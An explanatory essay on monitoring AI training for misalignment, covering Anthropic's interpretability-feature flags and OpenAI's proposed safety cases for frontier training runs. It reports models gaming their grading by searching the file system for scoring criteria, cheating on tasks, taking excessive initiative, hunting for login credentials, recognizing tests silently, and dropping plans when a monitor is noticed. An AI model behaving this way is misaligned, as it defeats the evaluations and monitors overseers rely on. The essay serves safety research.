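While training Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means) and unsafe behavior. Its researchers periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. They discarded cases in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and reviewed the most worrying of the rest. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation"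 feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score it.

The 99th-percentile threshold controls how often a feature triggers a flag on data like the calibration set, but it doesn't measure how many harmful transcripts the system misses. Anthropic never trained the model directly on the feature activations, which helps keep them informative. It did sometimes fix training problems that the monitoring had revealed. That could indirectly make the features less informative, since problems that activated them were more likely to be fixed than problems that didn't.

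Anthropic also compared the pretrained model with the finished one. Researchers took transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehavior, and had each model continue from there. Cheating on tasks and excessive initiative had increased most over post-training, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. The researchers had difficulty tracing these changes to particular internal representations, partly because the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

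A feature's label can be misleading. In one steering experiment, strengthening a model's "unsafe and risky code" feature made it refuse to continue a session in which an earlier version had searched for login credentials. Greater activity in such a feature might therefore mean that a model is closer to misbehaving or that it is more cautious. A developer who uses features to compare checkpoints in a safety case would have to show that each feature still has the same effect at the later checkpoint.

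### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

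Most of the proposed evidence comes from behavior. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists alignment evaluations, backtesting, worst-case stress tests, and tracking of evaluation awareness and attempts to game evaluations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set "blocking thresholds" for test recognition. They should also use checkpoints from training runs to attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) to find gaps. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its thoughts from monitors.

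The threshold for test recognition is the closest of these requirements to a developmental signal. Its usefulness depends on how developers measure recognition. With its natural language tool, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of the real conversations it examined. The tool could detect awareness even when models almost never mentioned it. If developers apply the threshold only to what a model writes, a model that recognizes tests without saying so could pass.

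OpenAI also wants someone from another team to look for flaws in each safety case and write a report, according to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Each senior reviewer could veto a run, and auditors would get enough access to verify the argument. After a serious incident, researchers would use ablation or resampling experiments to find out how training had produced the misbehavior. These experiments could reveal a good deal about how goals form, but they would begin only after such an incident.

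Mowshowitz considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt or intention to misbehave as an incident, even if the model strategically abandoned it. Internal signals matter here because a bookkeeping model that dropped its plan when it noticed a monitor might leave no evidence in its actions.

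None of the three accounts of the guidelines mentions the LLC or detected transitions, though OpenAI's full text is more detailed. The Anthropic analyses described above use features, steering and resampled behavior instead. Other published safety cases may have used either signal, but these examples don't show that developers have adopted them as evidence.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. But OpenAI doesn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on security and sandboxing. Even a modestly accurate internal signal can be useful in this kind of argument. A detector that catches 60% of harmful goals could help decide which runs to pause and investigate, while the sandbox limits the damage from the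 goals the detector misses. If the safety case depended on the claim that the model had no harmful goal, the same detector would leave a 5.3% chance that the claim was false.
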